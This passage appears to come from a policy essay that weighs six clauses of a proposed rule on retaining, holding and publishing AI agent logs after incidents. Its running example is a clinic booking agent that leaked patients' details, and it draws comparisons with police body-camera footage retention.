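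Clause 1 leaves the evidence with the company it could harm most, and a hash can't restore a log that the company deletes. But an outside board that held every clinic's logs would be an attractive target for thieves, so it is safer to send a copy outside the company only after an incident. ICE's requirement that officers explain every failure to record helps a little, because a false explanation is easier to punish than a missing file.

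The objection to clause 2 is that, for 180 days, the 2,940 patients whose bookings went well bear the risk that someone will steal their details, and they get nothing in return. Thirty days would have been enough to save Dana's log, since the first complaint arrived after 21. But nobody could have known that in advance, and agents that store notes for later sessions can take months to go wrong. For very sensitive work, the custodian could keep the list of steps for 180 days and delete the contents sooner, though investigators would then sometimes know what an agent did without learning why.

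Clause 3 could easily be used to keep every log. At the start of an investigation, any log "may share the cause", and a cautious lawyer will never advise deleting one. The result could be indefinite storage, as at ICE. The 30-day review should end the hold on most of the clinic's 3,000 logs within a month, because the clinic can identify the 60 errors by comparing addresses. It will end the hold on far fewer logs after an incident like the attack on Hugging Face, where investigators were still working out which agents had taken part.

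Under clause 4, the custodian must look for people it has harmed, though it may prefer not to find them. A clinic that checks only for identical surnames will notify fewer patients than one that compares every address. An investigator could check the search by testing a random sample of the bookings that the custodian considered correct. Notices frighten people, sometimes over a minor leak, such as a stranger learning the time of a dental appointment, but Dana should still decide whether the leak of her information matters.

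The number in clause 5 is arbitrary, and a company could describe one fault as two to stay below 50. A single error at each of 60 clinics might also go unnoticed, because no clinic would see more than one. The software company should therefore count errors across all its customers. A reviewer could treat errors as one fault if the same repair would have prevented them all. The clinic's 60 emails count together under that test, and the relevant entries would be public by 10 June.

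Clause 6 depends on a reviewer that mostly doesn't exist. Sogade's *Body-Worn Camera Footage Retention and Release* proposes a central agency to review police footage, as a middle course between publishing automatically and waiting for requests. An agency for agent logs would need people who understand both the software and the patients' privacy, and it would have to compete for them with AI companies, which pay very well. An understaffed reviewer might approve every delay because it had no time to examine the reasons. The rule should therefore require the independent body to publish the entries, with patients' details and working passwords removed, unless the reviewer has approved a request for delay by the deadline.
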